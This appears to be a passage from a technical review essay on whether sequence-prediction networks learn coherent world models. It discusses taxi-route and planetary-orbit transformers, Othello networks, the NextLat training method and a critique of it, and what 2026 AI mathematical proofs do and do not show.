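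They found a similar gap in large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

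### A faithful map that the network misreads

Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues examined the network trained on random routes and found a good map inside. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. Probes also predicted which intersection a turn would lead to in 89 percent of cases at intersections they weren't trained on.

The network used this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity to move the taxi to another corner next to the destination, and in 93 percent of 200 trials the network's next move was the right one from the new corner. Editing in a random corner worked only 8 percent of the time. They also found that the network represents the direction of the destination, like a compass. Without this representation, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

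They traced the errors to superposition. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true location gets weak, a similar representation can become stronger, and the network then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Intersections with the same legal turns usually have similar representations, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn.

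The harmful ones occur mostly in situations that training rarely covered. A taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination in only 0.1 percent of cases in the training data, compared with 5.4 percent in the test used to draw the map. The compression score also seems to measure the difficulty of these situations. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, although 94 of the pairs failed the compression test.

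Strengthening the true location signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. This is good evidence that the drawn map gave a misleading picture of what the network had learned. Still, 0.69 is well short of 1, and even a good map is of limited use if the network often fails to track the car's location.

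The defence also applies only to the network trained on random routes. By the same strict standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 percent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 percent in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Variety in the data mattered more than anything else they compared. Human text is extremely varied in subject, but people rarely write down pointless or mistaken steps, so in that respect it may be closer to shortest routes than to random ones.

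A network trained on random routes had as good a map as a larger network and made a third as many location errors, though its layers were only about a quarter as wide. This fits the idea that limiting a network's capacity improves it, but the comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of width.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also accounts for falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits learns Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

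To see what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of further training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. The correct answer is proportional to

*m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already represented these quantities should pick this up from a few examples, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different and meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same program found Newton's law when a model that knew the true masses and positions made the predictions.

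In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received the positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens, the network's internal map of which bins were close together was still imprecise. In a simpler version of the problem, doubling the number of bins made the error in this map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the amount of data cut it by slightly more than half. Widening the network's representations beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped.

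Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate errors. These networks predicted orbits better, but what they learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given.

| Positions the network can see | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
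| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions to go on, a network has to use something like Newton's method. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration comes from the force of gravity. A network with a long history can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. That also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting many points averages out the noise.

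The reply therefore shows that a transformer can represent forces, but it also strengthens the case against the fifth premise. When nothing constrained them to use forces, the networks fitted ellipses because ellipses predicted better. The simulations in both studies left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's laws described the data completely and a good compressor did not need Newton's. Data that ellipses do not fit, such as close encounters between planets, might have pushed a network towards Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues also used only probes and did not edit the represented forces to see whether the predictions changed.

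### Many narrow rules

Several studies suggest that networks often learn many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite two from 2024, one on an Othello network and the other on arithmetic in language models, that both describe the network's method as a "bag of heuristics". To add 47 and 36, for example, a network might combine a rule that favours answers in the eighties with another that favours answers ending in 3, which together pick out 83. Such a network can do well on familiar numbers but fail on longer ones.

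In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. Many of the boards it produced were wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The network seemed to have recovered just enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

Researchers tested whether networks generalize according to the state of an Othello board by training them on small sets of random labels for boards and seeing how they labelled new games. A network that does so should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. The transformer trained on Othello did this no more reliably than an untrained one, scoring 0.703 out of 1 against the untrained network's 0.708. It was worse at giving different labels to different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843, and was especially likely to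 give the same label to different boards that had the same legal moves.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Shai and colleagues, whose networks represented states differently even when they had the same next-token prediction. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since a probe can find a distinction that has little influence on what the network learns later. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar but distinct representations. A network that groups states by what can happen next can therefore still have a detailed map, although the grouping may make the map harder to use for a new task.

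Finzi and colleagues' work on epiplexity implies that a collection of narrow rules can also be a reasonable way for a network with limited computation to compress data. But the collection doesn't apply as widely as the general rule. Kumar and colleagues found a similar weakness in their fractured image networks, which produced the right picture but were hard to adapt.

### Training a network to summarise the past

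Vafa and colleagues ran an even simpler test, in which a marker moves left and right among five positions. The transformer did worse than every other type of network tested, including older recurrent ones. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and must store everything it will need later in a fixed-size summary. A transformer doesn't need such a summary because it can look back at every earlier token.

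*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which Jayden Teoh and colleagues at Microsoft Research first released in November 2025, adds that missing pressure. During training, a small companion network receives the transformer's internal state at one position, together with the token that comes next, and has to predict the transformer's state at the next position. The method, called NextLat, minimises

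next-token loss + *a* × error in the predicted state + *b* × difference in the token predictions

The last term compares the tokens that the predicted state would lead to with those that the real state would lead to, and *a* and *b* set the weight of the additions. Users don't need the companion network after training.

If the current state and the next token are enough to compute the next state, then one can predict a token, update the state, and repeat until the end of the text without looking back at earlier tokens. The current state must therefore contain everything from the past that matters for predicting the future, which makes it a belief state. Teoh and colleagues proved this for a network that meets both objectives perfectly, but ordinary next-token prediction doesn't guarantee it.

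NextLat was tested on the random taxi routes, alongside ordinary training and a method that predicts several future tokens at once. All the networks trained for six passes through the data instead of the single pass used originally.

| Training method | Compression score | Effective rank of the states | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
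| NextLat | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

NextLat's states used about a third as many dimensions as those of the ordinary network, and its map was somewhat more coherent. The network that predicted several tokens also had compact states and handled detours equally well, but its compression score was no better than the ordinary network's, so compact states don't guarantee a coherent map. Beckmann and colleagues later found that NextLat represented the streets much better than an ordinarily trained network did, with 95 percent of turns leading to the right intersection, compared with 82 percent. Behaviour improved only slightly, from 77.5 to 78.5 percent on their harder detour test.

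NextLat improved planning more clearly. On the number puzzle Countdown, accuracy rose from 33 percent to 55 percent when the companion network predicted one state ahead, and to 59 percent when it predicted eight. Predicting eight extra tokens did nearly as well, at 57 percent. In another task, the network must find the path from a hub to the end of one of several arms. Only the first step is hard, because the network has to look ahead along each arm to choose it. NextLat was the only method that solved almost all of these puzzles at every size tested.

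NextLat's benefits were slight for ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best NextLat model averaged 59.2 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.8 percent for ordinary training. Its loss on new text was about 0.05 bits per token higher, so it compressed text slightly less well even though its training pushed it towards compact states. The second premise links these two kinds of compression, but at this scale they conflicted slightly.

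### A critique of predicting one state ahead

In September 2026, Wang, Cai and Hong, in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, argued that a network can predict the next state as well as possible and still be a poor simulator. In their simplest example, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. The best possible prediction has an average squared error of about 1 after one step, but the error after *K* steps is

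(1 − 0.9^(2*K*)) / (1 − 0.9²)

times as large. In their experiment it grew from 0.998 to 5.10 over 16 steps. The true rule gives the same error, so better training can't reduce it. A system that always follows the average path imagines one future where there are many, and a world model has to add fresh randomness at each step.

When the rule is nonlinear, repeating the best one-step prediction gets even the average wrong. Suppose each value is the square of the previous one plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the current value is 0. Repeating the prediction gives 0 after two steps, but the true average is 1 because the second step squares the noise from the first.

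Wang and colleagues criticised LeNEPA, a method for numerical time series, and their objection applies only partly to NextLat. NextLat's companion network receives the actual next token, so the randomness enters through the choice of token and the network doesn't have to average over possible futures. Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a short history reveals a hidden quantity that a single observation can't. A transformer's state already draws on the whole history, so it isn't limited to a single observation.

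Their broader point, that a low one-step error doesn't prove a simulation will stay accurate over many steps, does carry over. Teoh and colleagues tested this on text by having the companion network draft several tokens for the main model to check. When trained to predict one state ahead, the companion network drafted about three acceptable tokens on average before the main model rejected one. That is enough to speed up text generation, but it is a short horizon for a world model.

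### Why the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle the question

Frontier models proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, which shows that a finished system can reason far beyond its training text. The proofs don't show how much of that ability comes from predicting text, because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning and the models can try many approaches before settling on an answer. Tests on networks trained to predict taxi routes or board game moves are therefore still useful.

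This extra training develops the abilities that prediction develops least. As Dalla Riva pointed out, the prediction loss barely rewards a network for knowing whether a mathematical argument is valid, but a reward for correct proofs depends almost entirely on validity.

The models that found the new proofs may still have gained most of their ability from pretraining. In the model that Li and colleagues tested on contest problems, reinforcement learning seemed mainly to make existing skill more reliable. But that model was much weaker than the ones that found the proofs, and longer reinforcement learning may produce methods that no pretrained model has.

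Removing one kind of training at a time wouldn't show how much each contributes either. A network without pretraining would almost never write a correct proof, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. A fairer experiment would give the same reinforcement learning to networks that reached the same loss on the same text but had more or less coherent world models.
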